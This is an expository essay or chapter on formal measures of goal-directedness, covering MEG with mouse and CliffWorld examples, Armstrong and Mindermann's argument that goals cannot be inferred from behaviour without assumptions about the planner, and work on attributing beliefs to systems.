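$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid a,s]}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid a',s]}}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[U \mid a,s]$ is the expected utility of action $a$ in situation $s$. The number $\beta$, the *rationality parameter*, sets how reliably the modelled agent picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ it picks at random. As $\beta$ rises it picks the better action more and more often, and when $\beta$ is infinite it never picks a worse one. A negative $\beta$ makes it favour worse actions. Trying every level of success therefore amounts to trying every value of $\beta$, and we can write the measure as

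$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \left(\ln \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \ln \frac{1}{n_t}\right)\right]$$

where $n_t$ is the number of actions available at decision $t$. The average $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is over what the system actually does.

MacDermott and colleagues consider a mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. If cheese has a utility of 1 and no cheese a utility of −1, the modelled mouse goes towards the cheese with odds of $e^{2\beta}$ to 1. These match the real mouse's odds of 4 to 1 when $\beta = \ln 2$. The average log-likelihood is then $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2$, or about −0.50. Chance gives $\ln \tfrac{1}{2}$, or about −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats. For a mouse that always goes towards the cheese, the best $\beta$ is infinite, the log-likelihood is 0, and the score is 0.69. The same calculation gives the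 other rows of the table.

| Probability of going towards the cheese | Best $\beta$ | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| 1 | ∞ | 0.69 |

The score rises slowly at first, so a mouse that is right four times in five gets little more than a quarter of the maximum. The perfect mouse's score of 0.69 nats equals one bit, which is how much the cheese explanation saved per choice when we added up description lengths. Unlike that calculation, MEG doesn't count the bits needed to state the goal.

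If we have only a record of the mouse's choices, we can average over the record instead. A short record tends to give the mouse too high a score, because we choose $\beta$ after seeing what it did. A mouse that tosses a coin and happens to find the cheese 12 times out of 20 scores 0.02 instead of 0. This effect shrinks as the record gets longer.

### Success is all that counts

A mouse that always turns right scores 0 for the goal of reaching cheese. Any positive $\beta$ improves the prediction when the cheese is on the right but worsens it by more when the cheese is on the left, so the best value is $\beta = 0$. The same mouse scores the full 0.69 for the goal of being in the right-hand branch.

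For a known goal, in fact, nothing about the system affects the score except its expected utility. The best $\beta$ is always the one that makes the modelled agent exactly as successful as the system. The model's average log-likelihood is then minus its own entropy, even if the system's choices follow quite a different pattern. If $H_{\max}(u)$ is the entropy of the most random policy with expected utility $u$, and $u$ is what the system achieves, then

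$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \sum_t \ln n_t - H_{\max}(u)$$

The first term is the entropy of acting purely at random, so the score is the amount of randomness that any policy must give up to do as well as the system. This is a reasonable measure of how unlikely the system is to do so well by accident. But what the system does in pursuit of the goal affects the score only if it makes the system more successful. The two mice that reach the cheese 80 per cent of the time both score 0.19, even though one of them does much better on the right than on the left.

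### Scale, bounds and influence

MacDermott and colleagues prove several properties that such a measure should have. The score doesn't change if we multiply every utility by the same nonzero number or add a constant to all of them. This matters because the numbers in a utility function are partly arbitrary. For example, we could give cheese a utility of 1 and an empty branch 0, as in the earlier examples. The best $\beta$ for the 0.8 mouse would then be $\ln 4$ instead of $\ln 2$, but the predicted policy, and so the score, would be the same. In general, fixing the expected utility on one scale also fixes it on the other, so the most random policies with that expected utility are the same on both.

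If we couldn't adjust $\beta$, measured goal-directedness would depend on the scale of the utilities. Suppose we keep $\beta$ at 1, as happens if we simply plug a utility function into the older framework. Doubling the utilities then raises the log-likelihood for the perfect mouse from −0.13 to −0.018. For the 0.8 mouse, the log-likelihood falls from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than chance, so the goal would no longer explain that mouse's behaviour even though only the scale has changed.

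MEG is never negative, because chance is always one of the policies we try. It is never more than $\sum_t \ln n_t$, because no log-likelihood can be above 0. A system reaches this maximum if it follows the goal's single best policy or its single worst one. The maximum grows with the number of decisions and options, so we can't directly compare scores from problems of different sizes.

The score is 0 for any goal that the system can't affect. If nothing the mouse does changes whether it gets cheese, every policy has the same expected utility. The most random policy with that utility is to act at random, so it is the only one we try, and it can't predict the mouse's behaviour better than chance.

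### Goals on the way to other goals

Suppose a mouse has to press a lever, which opens a box of cheese an hour later. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if the mouse's choices affect the cheese only through the lever, the mouse must score at least as high for the lever as for the cheese. They call the lever a *pseudo-terminal goal*, since the mouse behaves just as it would if the lever were what it ultimately wanted.

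The proof turns any utility function for the cheese into one for the lever. We score each position of the lever by the expected utility of what follows from it:

$$U_{\text{lever}}(s) = \sum_t P(t \mid s)\, U_{\text{cheese}}(t)$$

If pressing the lever opens the box 70 per cent of the time, the utility function for the lever gives pressing it a score of 0.7. Every policy then has the same expected utility under this function as under the one for cheese, so every prediction we could derive from a goal about cheese also follows from some goal about the lever. Another goal about the lever may fit the mouse's behaviour even more closely.

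The result doesn't apply to everything that comes between an action and its goal. In the forked corridor, the mouse has to enter a branch to get the cheese, but which branch depends on where the cheese is. A mouse that always goes to the cheese ends up on the left half the time, as a random mouse would. It therefore scores 0 for any goal that concerns only which branch it is in, but 0.69 for the cheese. The result would hold if we considered both the branch and the location of the cheese, because together they determine whether the mouse gets the cheese.

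If what we do today affects next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, then behaviour that is goal-directed towards next week's state is at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's. We can therefore find evidence of a more distant goal tomorrow, without waiting a week.

### Several decisions in a row

When one decision leads to another, the modelled agent has to take the consequences into account. We start from the last decision, where the value of an action is just its expected utility, and work backwards:

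$$Q_t(a \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[U_t + \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_{t+1}(a' \mid s')}\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next situation. The modelled agent chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{\beta Q_t}$. The term with the logarithm is a softened version of the best next action's value. It approaches that value as $\beta$ increases, but at lower $\beta$ it is also larger when there are several good actions to choose from.

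For example, suppose a corridor forks and each branch forks again, so there are four dead ends. If only one has cheese, a mouse that always reaches it scores $\ln 4$, or 1.39. If three have cheese, a mouse that always finds cheese scores only $\ln(4/3)$, or 0.29, because the most random policy that always succeeds takes each of the three successful routes a third of the time. If all four have cheese, the mouse scores 0.

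In any maze that doesn't involve chance, a mouse that always succeeds scores the logarithm of the ratio of possible routes to successful ones, provided all the routes have the same number of decisions and options. A mouse that pursues an easy goal perfectly therefore still gets a low score.

An algorithm can find the best $\beta$ by starting from any value and adjusting it repeatedly. At each step, it works out the modelled agent's policy and compares that policy's expected utility with the system's. It raises $\beta$ if the system does better and lowers it if the system does worse. The log-likelihood has a single peak as $\beta$ varies, so the search can't get stuck on a lower one. For a perfect policy, the best $\beta$ is infinite, so the algorithm can approach the true score but never reach it.

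This calculation requires a record of the system's behaviour and the ability to try out other policies in the same environment. MacDermott and colleagues note that the calculation may be impractical in large environments.

### When we don't know the goal

Sometimes we suspect that a system has a goal but can't say what it is. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown way. They extend MEG to such cases by taking the highest score among a class of utility functions.

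The class can include every utility function of some chosen variables. Scale doesn't matter, so if the variable is whether the mouse gets cheese, there are effectively only three possibilities: the mouse prefers cheese, prefers no cheese, or doesn't care. If the variables include the system's own actions, any policy without randomness can get the maximum score, so the score depends heavily on which variables we choose.

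For larger classes, the utility function can be a neural network that takes in a state of the environment and returns a number. The algorithm then adjusts the network as well as $\beta$, giving higher utility to outcomes that the system reaches more often than the modelled agent does.

With a network, however, the search may stop at a local maximum, a utility function that predicts better than any slightly different one but worse than some very different one. The resulting score is therefore only a lower bound on how well the best goal predicts the behaviour. A high score shows that some goal predicts the behaviour well, while a low score might mean that there is no such goal or that the search missed it. In large environments we would also have to estimate the expected utilities by sampling, which makes even the lower bound approximate.

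### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions of the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner, but the rest of the top row is a cliff. At each step, the wind has a 30 per cent chance of pushing the agent one extra square up. The agent gets 10 points for each step on the goal square, loses 10 for each step on the cliff, and loses 1 for each step anywhere else. For the unknown-goal scores, a small neural network could assign any utility to each square.

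One experiment enlarged the goal to a region extending 1, 2, 3 or 4 squares along the top row and down the last column, and measured the best policy for each version. The unknown-goal scores are averages over several runs, because the network starts from random settings.

| Length of goal region | Known goal (nats) | Unknown goal (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
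| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

The known-goal score falls sharply when the region grows from one square to two. MacDermott and colleagues explain that more policies do well when the goal is easy, so doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. The mouse in a maze with cheese at three of the four dead ends is a small example.

The paper describes the score as decreasing as the task gets easier, but the score rises again from 16.8 to 18.9 when the region grows from three squares to four. Luck can't explain the rise, because the known-goal calculation has no random element. One possible reason is that a perfect policy's score depends on how many ways of acting are exactly as good as the best one. A larger region adds some equally good ways but may also make one route strictly better than routes that used to tie with it. The algorithm may also have stopped at different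 finite values of $\beta$ for the two regions, whereas a perfect policy requires an infinite $\beta$.

The unknown-goal score stays between 32 and 35 throughout because the best policy consistently heads for the same nearby part of the region, even when the region is four squares long. Maps of the squares the agent visits show this pattern. A utility function that rewards only that part of the region predicts the agent's behaviour much better than the true reward does, because fewer policies score well on it.

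The measure thus favours whichever goal is hardest to reach by accident, which may not be the goal that produced the behaviour. With four goal squares, the true reward scores 18.9, while the narrower goal the network found scores 35.4. MEG has no penalty for specifying a goal in more detail, so we can freely narrow the goal to fit what the agent happened to do.

With one goal square, the unknown-goal score averages 34.3, which is lower than the known-goal score of 37.8. If the network can represent the true reward, which seems likely with only 40 squares, the highest score in the class must be at least 37.8. The lower bound is therefore too low, because the search did not find the best utility function.

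The other experiment measured policies that take a random action at a fixed rate and otherwise take the best one.

| Rate of random actions | Known goal (nats) | Unknown goal (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores approach 0 as the behaviour becomes more random, which is what they should do. The unknown-goal result is reassuring, because it shows that even a flexible class of goals can't make random movement look purposeful. (The tiny rise in the known-goal score at the end could mean that the policy had begun to do slightly worse than chance, since that also counts as evidence.)

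The known-goal score is already surprisingly low at a rate of 0.1. An agent that takes the best action at least nine times in ten scores only 2.4 nats for the goal it is pursuing, and more than ten times as much for a goal found by the network. Much of this is probably because MEG models an agent that makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas these policies make both equally often.

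Suppose an agent faces two choices and gets each wrong 10 per cent of the time, losing 1 point for one mistake and 10 points for the other. Under the best-fitting model, the agent would make the 1-point mistake 43 per cent of the time and the 10-point mistake about 7 per cent of the time, which gives a score of 0.46 nats. If both mistakes are given the same penalty instead, the model fits perfectly and the score rises to 0.74. A random step onto the cliff is also a mistake with a large penalty, so a utility function with a smaller penalty for the cliff would fit the careless agent better.

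### Cheese that isn't there

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that this kind of definition confuses pursuing a goal with being able to reach it. They describe three cases in which random behaviour seems as good as any other.

- A mouse wanders through a maze that has no cheese. Since no strategy leads to cheese, all of them are equally good, and wandering looks the same as searching.
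- A stone takes the place of the mouse. It can't move, so it does as well as any cheese-loving stone could.
- A black hole takes the place of the cheese. The mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

They conclude that unless we qualify the definition, any agent is goal-directed towards anything outside its influence.

This would be a serious problem if the score measured how close a policy comes to the best one, as some other researchers' measures do. For example, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) evaluates a language-model agent in a grid partly by the share of its moves that are among the best available. It finds that the agent's policy gets further from the best one as the grids get larger and have more obstacles. This kind of measure is informative when some moves are better than others, but in a maze with no cheese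 every move is among the best, so every mouse would get a perfect mark.

MEG gives the opposite result because it compares the goal with chance. When every policy has the same expected utility, the goal predicts behaviour no better than chance, and the score is 0. The mouse without cheese therefore scores 0 for cheese, and the stone also scores 0. The stone's maximum score is $\ln 1 = 0$ in any case, because it has only one available action.

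Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this result may deal with the stone, but they are less sure about the black hole. The mouse's choices can lead through different states, even though the outcome has the same utility, so it isn't obvious that the mouse has no influence. This doesn't change the score for the goal they describe, because the proof needs only that every policy has the same expected utility. That holds if the mouse always ends up in the black hole and the goal concerns nothing else. If the goal also includes getting there quickly, some policies do better than others, and a mouse that hurries can score above 0. That seems right, because a mouse could hurry towards a black hole on purpose.

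Their remaining objection is that 0 is also the highest possible score in these cases. All behaviours tie, so a score of 0 doesn't show that a mouse in an empty maze has no interest in cheese. MacDermott and colleagues would agree, since they regard MEG as a measure of evidence and say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. Still, the score would mislead someone who reads it as the amount of goal-directedness in the mouse. We could learn more by putting cheese in the maze, which changes the environment and therefore the score.

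### Running away from the cheese

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets 0.69, the same score as a mouse that always runs towards it. This follows from allowing negative values of $\beta$, and also from the rule about scale, which permits multiplying the utilities by −1.

MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the measure concerns how likely a system's performance is to be an accident. Missing the cheese every time is no more accidental than finding it every time. A mouse that always misses the cheese appears to have the goal of avoiding it.

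For anyone who finds the result odd, they also suggest making the score negative whenever the system does worse than a random policy would. The mouse that runs away would then score −0.69 for reaching cheese and 0.69 for avoiding it. However, changing the sign of the utilities would now change the score. When we don't know the goal and take the highest score over a class of possible goals, the correction makes no difference as long as the class contains the opposite of every goal in it.

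### The thermostat's perfect score

A simple thermostat can detect whether a room is too cold or warm enough, and can turn the boiler on or off. Suppose its goal is a comfortable room, and the best action is to turn the boiler on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. The thermostat always does this, so it scores 0.69 nats per decision, the maximum for two options and the same score as the perfect mouse. Over 100 independent readings it would score 69 nats.

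Bennett's rule about the switch would also predict every decision with certainty, so it would score 0.69 above chance. But the rule isn't part of the calculation, which compares the goal only with chance.

Running in circles gives a similar result. Suppose a triangle keeps circling through the four squares of a two-by-two block in an open room, much like the circling triangle that Orseau and colleagues classified as a device. At each step, two of its four moves would keep it inside the block. The goal of staying in the block therefore scores at least $\ln 2$ per step, or 17.3 nats over 25 steps, which is half the maximum. A rule about which way to turn also explains the direction, but again the calculation doesn't include it.

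How much better a goal predicts behaviour depends on what we compare it with. Instead of chance, we can use the best reflex rule. A reflex rule gives each action a fixed probability in response to each thing the system can sense. The table shows how much better the goal predicts each decision than chance or the best reflex rule does.

| System and goal | Lead over chance (nats) | Lead over the best reflex rule (nats) |
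|---|---|---|
| Thermostat, comfortable room | 0.69 | 0 |
| Mouse that always goes to the cheese, cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Mouse that goes to the cheese four times in five, cheese | 0.19 | 0 |
| Mouse that always turns right, cheese | 0 | −0.69 |

No goal in the last column has a positive lead, and none could in such simple cases, because the best reflex rule gives the true probability of each action and no prediction can do better than that on average. A goal can beat chance on accuracy alone, but it can beat reflex rules only if we also count the length of each explanation, as we did when the mouse's list of reflexes grew.

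## False beliefs and mistakes

A mouse comes to the fork in its corridor and runs left, although the cheese is on the right. We could explain this in at least four ways:

- It wants cheese but believes the cheese is on the left, where it was yesterday.
- It dislikes cheese and knows where the cheese is.
- It wants to be on the left, whatever is there.
- It wants cheese and knows where it is, but always picks the worse branch.

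To predict which way the mouse will turn, we need to know more than that it wants cheese. We also need to know what it believes and how it chooses an action based on its goals and beliefs. The measures in the last two sections mostly fixed both in advance, by working out the best moves from the real maze and allowing only simple kinds of error.

### The price of each freedom

Suppose we watch the mouse for 20 runs, with the cheese on the right in ten of them. If the mouse has true beliefs and always takes the better branch, wanting cheese is compatible with only one sequence of turns. If we also allow it to be wrong about the cheese every time, wanting cheese is compatible with that sequence and the one with every left and right turn swapped. If we may choose a separate belief for every run, wanting cheese is compatible with all 1,048,576 possible sequences.

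If we spread the probability evenly over the sequences we allow, the goal alone gives what the mouse actually did a probability of 1. Allowing a belief that is either always true or always false lowers this to 1/2, and allowing a separate belief for each run lowers it to about one in a million, the same as tossing a coin for each run. The goal takes 6 bits to describe, the single belief adds 1, and the separate beliefs add 20. The explanation with separate beliefs therefore takes 26 bits, 6 more than chance. Choosing separately for each run whether the mouse acts sensibly would take just as many.

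Attributing a false belief to the mouse can still help explain its behaviour if we can state the belief briefly and before we see what the mouse does. Suppose a coin toss decides where the cheese goes before each run, and the mouse always goes to the side where the cheese was on the previous run. On average it finds cheese half the time, so its MEG for reaching cheese is 0. Yet we can predict every turn after the first by assuming that the mouse wants cheese and expects it to stay put. If we calculated MEG in the world the mouse seems to believe in, where the cheese doesn't move, it would be the full 0.69 per choice.

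All four explanations predict a left turn in the original run, where the cheese was on the left yesterday and is on the right today. In new circumstances, some of them can predict different behaviour.

| Explanation | Cheese still on the left today | Cheese on the right, and the mouse sees it first |
|---|---|---|
| Wants cheese, expects it where it was yesterday | Left | Right |
| Dislikes cheese, knows where it is | Right | Left |
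| Wants to be on the left | Left | Left |
| Wants cheese, knows where it is, picks the worse branch | Right | Left |

The last column also tests whether the mouse has a belief or only a habit of going back to yesterday's place. A mouse with only the habit would go left even after seeing the cheese on the right.

The second and fourth explanations predict the same behaviour in both tests, and no further test would distinguish them. A mouse that dislikes cheese and always picks the better branch behaves exactly like one that likes cheese and always picks the worse branch.

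### Goals and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) made this into a general argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They asked whether an AI system could work out what a person wants by watching them. To make the task easier, they assumed the system had perfect knowledge of the environment and of what the person would do in every situation.

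They divide the explanation of a person's policy $\pi$ into a reward function $R$, which represents the goal, and a *planner* $p$, which takes any reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. A pair $(p, R)$ fits the person if $p(R) = \pi$.

If anything can be a planner, every goal fits every policy, because we can pair any goal with a planner that returns the observed policy regardless of the goal. Shah's argument that any behaviour maximises some utility function relied on a contrived goal, whereas here the goal can be ordinary because the planner is contrived.

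Counting description length as a cost dealt with contrived goals, so we might expect it to deal with contrived planners too. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it doesn't, using three pairs that fit any policy without randomness:

- The planner returns the observed policy whatever the goal, and the goal gives every outcome a reward of zero. The mouse wants nothing.
- The planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the goal rewards exactly what the policy does. The mouse wants to make the very turns it makes.
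- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the goal penalises exactly what the policy does. The mouse hates every turn it makes, and makes it for that reason.

They call these pairs *degenerate*. The proof that they are nearly as simple as any other pair has three steps.

1. Given any pair that fits, a short program can compute the policy by applying the planner to the goal.
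2. Given the policy, another short program can build each of the degenerate pairs.
3. A degenerate pair is therefore longer than the simplest pair that fits by at most the length of these short programs.

If $K$ is Kolmogorov complexity and $c$ is the length of the additions, then for every pair $(p,R)$ that fits,

$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \le K(p,R) + c$$

As before, $c$ depends on the programming language, but in an ordinary language the additions take only a few lines.

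We can also make a new pair by reversing both the goal and the planner. We put a minus sign in front of the goal, and we change the planner so that it does for any goal what the old planner would have done for the opposite goal. The two changes cancel out, so the policy stays the same, and the description is barely longer.

The table uses invented figures to apply this to the mouse that gets past ten kinds of obstacle. The mouse's behaviour comes from a 40-bit search for a route and a 6-bit goal.

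| Explanation | Planner (bits) | Goal (bits) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants cheese, searches well | 40 | 6 | 46 |
| Hates cheese, searches for the worst way to avoid it | 41 | 7 | 48 |
| Wants nothing, would act this way regardless | 49 | 1 | 50 |
| Wants to do exactly what it does | 3 | 48 | 51 |
| Hates doing exactly what it does | 4 | 49 | 53 |

The natural explanation is the shortest, but by only 2 bits, which gives it odds of 4 to 1 over its reversal. Watching the mouse for longer won't improve those odds because, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, no data can change the relative probability of two theories that make exactly the same predictions.

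Counting computing time as well, as Kosoy does, doesn't solve the problem. The planner that ignores its goal runs about as fast as the policy. The planner that picks the most rewarded action is slower, because it runs the policy once for each action it considers. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that if this planner has access to the reward function's program, it can find the policy inside and run it only once. They also considered requiring the planner and the goal to be about equally complex. This excludes the three degenerate pairs, but we could use one of them in some situations and another in the rest, and so divide the complexity between planner and goal however we liked.

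### Alice's poker hand

Even if a person chooses perfectly, their behaviour can fit opposite goals, depending on what they believe. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a full house in a poker game against Bob. Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand.

She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that Bob probably can't beat her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he probably has the tens. These goals are opposites in this hand, but either way she acts rationally on her estimate.

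These explanations, unlike the reversed pair, predict different behaviour in other situations. If Alice knew Bob's cards and wanted money, she would call when her hand was better than his. If she wanted him to win, she would call when it was worse. Even this test works only if she acts sensibly on what she knows.

### Which goal, and whether there is one

To give the mouse what it wants, we have to know whether it likes or hates cheese. But our definition of goal-directedness requires only that some goal explain its behaviour better than the rival explanations do. One might reply to Armstrong and Mindermann that we can know whether this is so without knowing which goal the mouse has.

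The reply works for the first two rows of the table. In both, everything the mouse does follows from a short goal about cheese and a general search method. These explanations take 46 and 48 bits, while the list of reflexes for ten obstacles takes 85. Whichever of the two is right, a goal explains the mouse's behaviour far better than the list.

The third row is harder to dismiss, because it has no goal and takes only 4 bits more than the first. If we count it as a rival explanation, the goal's advantage stays at 4 bits however many obstacles the mouse gets past. The same limit appeared when we allowed every program as a possible device. The planner in the third row still contains a search for a way to the cheese, although its official goal is empty.

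We can tell these explanations apart by putting a different goal into the same planner. If we replace cheese with water in the first row, the planner predicts that the mouse will dig and climb to reach water. In the third row, the prediction stays the same whatever goal we put in, so the goal contributes nothing to it. In the fourth row, the goal does affect the prediction, but its description is as long as the policy's, and we can't state the goal without listing or computing what the mouse does.

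So the reply holds if we accept only planners that would work for other goals, require the goal to be much simpler than the behaviour, and exclude rival rules that contain such a planner. Even then, the goal must explain the behaviour better than the remaining rules. It doesn't in the open corridor, where turning towards the smell explains the mouse's choices just as well. If we accept anything as a planner, the reply fails for every system, because one of the pairs that fit its behaviour will have no goal.

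People are harder to model than mice. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete planner for a person would have to specify the size of every such bias. It would also have to distinguish mistakes from unusual preferences, and people's judgements about this vary between cultures and with the order of the questions.

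They conclude that any pair we would find reasonable for a person probably contains a lot of information that isn't in the policy, though this part of the argument is a conjecture. If it is right, the reasonable pair is considerably longer than the degenerate ones, and a strict count of bits would favour the explanation in which the person wants nothing. A person would then count as less goal-directed than the mouse.

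I think this conclusion depends too much on demanding a complete explanation.

The argument compares full accounts of everything a person would do in any situation. A rough explanation, such as "she wants coffee and usually takes the quickest way to get it", doesn't need to include social security numbers, and it may still save more bits than any rule of similar length. The argument is therefore a stronger objection to identifying someone's exact goals than to calling them goal-directed.

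### Mistakes that repeat

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that to get further, we need *normative assumptions* about what goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. We can't learn these from observation alone. People must already share many of them, since they often agree about what somebody wants and when that person is being irrational.

MEG relies on the strong assumption that the agent knows how its environment works and makes mistakes only at random. This works well for a mouse that is merely clumsy, because random mistakes tend to even out over many runs, while mistakes that always go in the same direction add up.

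Suppose a mouse wants cheese but always goes left, because the right-hand branch smells of cat and the mouse wrongly believes there is a cat in it. It finds cheese in ten runs out of 20. If we assume the mouse wants cheese, we can predict its turns no better than chance, so the probability of all 20 is about one in a million. If we assume it wants to be on the left, the probability is 1. After 40 runs, the odds in favour of the wrong goal have grown from a million to one to a trillion to one.

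We would correctly conclude that the mouse has a goal but misidentify what it is. We would also have given the same score to a mouse that had no goal and turned left out of habit. More runs in the same corridor won't correct either error, but washing the floor might. If the mouse then starts going to the cheese on both sides, wanting the cheese and having a mistaken fear would explain its behaviour before and after the washing, while wanting to be on the left would explain only its behaviour before.

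Some researchers have built specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, into their models and inferred them along with the person's preferences. This helps if the person's actual bias is among those in the model. Each added bias also makes the model more flexible, so it has to improve predictions enough to justify the extra flexibility.

### Internal states as beliefs

Mathematical work on the intentional stance contains two definitions of what it means to attribute a belief to a system. One is based on the system's internal states. Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl and Simon McGregor developed it in 2021 for systems that only observe, and Biehl and Virgo extended it in 2022 to systems that act.

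As McGregor and colleagues summarise this work, an *interpretation map* assigns to each internal state of a system a set of probabilities for the hidden state of its surroundings. The map must be consistent over time, which means that when an input moves the system into a new internal state, the probabilities assigned to that state must be those Bayes' rule gives. For systems that act, Biehl and Virgo use a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a decision problem in which the agent has incomplete information about the current situation and aims to maximise its expected reward, with later rewards counting for less.

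For example, suppose a mouse has two internal states. A smell from the left puts it in state 1 and it runs left, while a smell from the right puts it in state 2 and it runs right. The cheese moves to a random side before each smell, and the smell comes from that side nine times in ten. We can then read state 1 as a belief that the cheese is on the left with probability 0.9, and the mouse acts as it should if it wants cheese.

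But we could equally suppose the smell comes from the correct side eight times in ten, and read the same state as a probability of 0.8. Or we could suppose the smell usually comes from the wrong side. State 1 is then a belief that the cheese is probably on the right, and the mouse runs left to avoid it. All three readings are consistent. McGregor and colleagues note that the conditions for a consistent interpretation are fairly weak, and that when one exists, it is not unique.

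### Beliefs as imagined environments

In their two papers, McGregor and colleagues ignore internal states and start from a complete description of the system's behaviour, which they call a *transducer*. A transducer gives a probability for each possible output. After each output and input, it turns into another transducer, which describes how the system will behave from then on.

The explanation is a *teleo-environment*, an imagined environment that receives the system's actions and returns sensory inputs. At each step it also produces a signal for success or no success, which the system doesn't receive. If $S(\pi,\varepsilon)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ succeeds at least once in teleo-environment $\varepsilon$, then we may attribute $\varepsilon$ to the system when

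$$S(\pi,\varepsilon) \ge S(\pi',\varepsilon) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi'$$

The teleo-environment represents the system's beliefs and its goal together. The real environment doesn't appear in the definition, so false beliefs need no special treatment. For example, a mouse that mistakenly runs left is doing the best it can in an imagined corridor with cheese on the left.

This standard is very permissive. Every system meets it for an environment in which success is impossible, since all policies then do equally well. Even a stone meets it if we attribute to the stone a belief that it is in such an environment. Every deterministic policy is also the only best policy for some goal and environment. In the construction that proves this, each step brings success with probability 3/4 as long as the system keeps to its policy. Success must never be certain at any step, because the system's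 later actions would then make no difference and other policies would also be optimal.

The main positive result is that if we may attribute a teleo-environment to a system now, we may attribute an updated version after it acts and receives an input. McGregor and colleagues call this way of updating the attributed beliefs *value-laden filtering*. It is Bayesian, but we update on the assumption that the system hasn't succeeded yet, even if it probably has, as well as on the action and the input.

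We can picture their example as a spy who wants at least one message to reach headquarters. The first message has a 0.9 chance of getting through. If it does, headquarters starts listening on channel A, and otherwise it listens on channel B. The spy has to send a second message without knowing whether the first arrived. Headquarters is probably listening on A, but a second message on A gets through only if the first one did, so it doesn't help. Sending on A leaves the overall chance of success at 0.9, and sending on B raises it to 1.

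A spy who chooses B may be 90 per cent sure the first message arrived, and be planning for the only case in which the second message makes a difference. An observer who sees this choice might instead conclude that the spy believes the first message failed. McGregor and colleagues prove that we can always switch to a description with ordinary Bayesian updating by changing the imagined environment so that success can happen only once. The two descriptions attribute different beliefs to the spy but predict the same behaviour.

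Their framework also treats beliefs as the same if they describe the same state of the world, so it can't distinguish believing that a jar holds seven biscuits from believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that such differences probably matter for explaining delays and errors, because someone can know the first fact and still need time to work out the second.

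### The absent-minded driver

Some behaviour that looks like a mistake is the best a system can do. McGregor and colleagues adapt a well-known puzzle about a driver on a motorway with endless identical exits. The driver wants to leave at the second exit but has no memory, so can't tell whether they have passed any exits.

A driver without memory has to treat every exit alike. If the driver continues with probability $q$ each time, the chance of passing the first exit and leaving at the second is $q(1-q)$. This is highest when $q$ is one half, giving a success rate of one in four, so tossing a fair coin at every exit is the driver's only optimal policy. If we know the goal and the limitation, we can predict the driver's policy exactly, including that it will be random.

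The beliefs we attribute to this driver don't update in the usual way. A driver who remembered passing one exit would certainly leave at the next, but this driver tosses the coin again. MEG gives the driver a score of 0 for leaving at the second exit, because tossing a coin at every exit is the same as choosing at random.

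## What the degree measures

The driver who tosses a coin at every exit is doing everything possible to leave at the second one, yet scores 0, so the score doesn't measure how hard the driver is trying. The phrase "to the degree that" is vague, and the measures considered so far use different quantities to make it precise.

Someone who says that a mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese is low could mean several things. She might be unsure whether the mouse is after cheese at all (low *confidence*), or sure that it is but think it isn't trying very hard (low *strength* of pursuit). The mouse might be trying hard but be bad at finding cheese (low *ability*). Or the cheese might be so easy to reach that reaching it shows very little (low *difficulty*).

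### Confidence grows as we watch

Orseau and colleagues ask how much sense it makes to call a system an agent, and they answer with a probability. A probability measures confidence, although the question sounds like one about degree.

Suppose chance is the only rival explanation, and the goal explanation correctly states how often the mouse goes to the cheese. Each choice then adds the same amount, on average, to the log odds in favour of the goal. If the odds start even, we can work out how many choices we typically need to watch to reach a given level of confidence.

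| Probability of going to the cheese | Nats per choice | Choices for odds of 20 to 1 | Choices for odds of a million to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 | 16 | 72 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 149 | 687 |

We would need 687 choices to be as confident about the mouse that goes to the cheese three times in five as we were about the perfect mouse after 20. As the choices accumulate, the probability of the goal explanation approaches 1 for all three mice. It would approach 0 if a rival explanation predicted the choices even slightly better on average, and would settle in between only if the two explanations predicted equally well.

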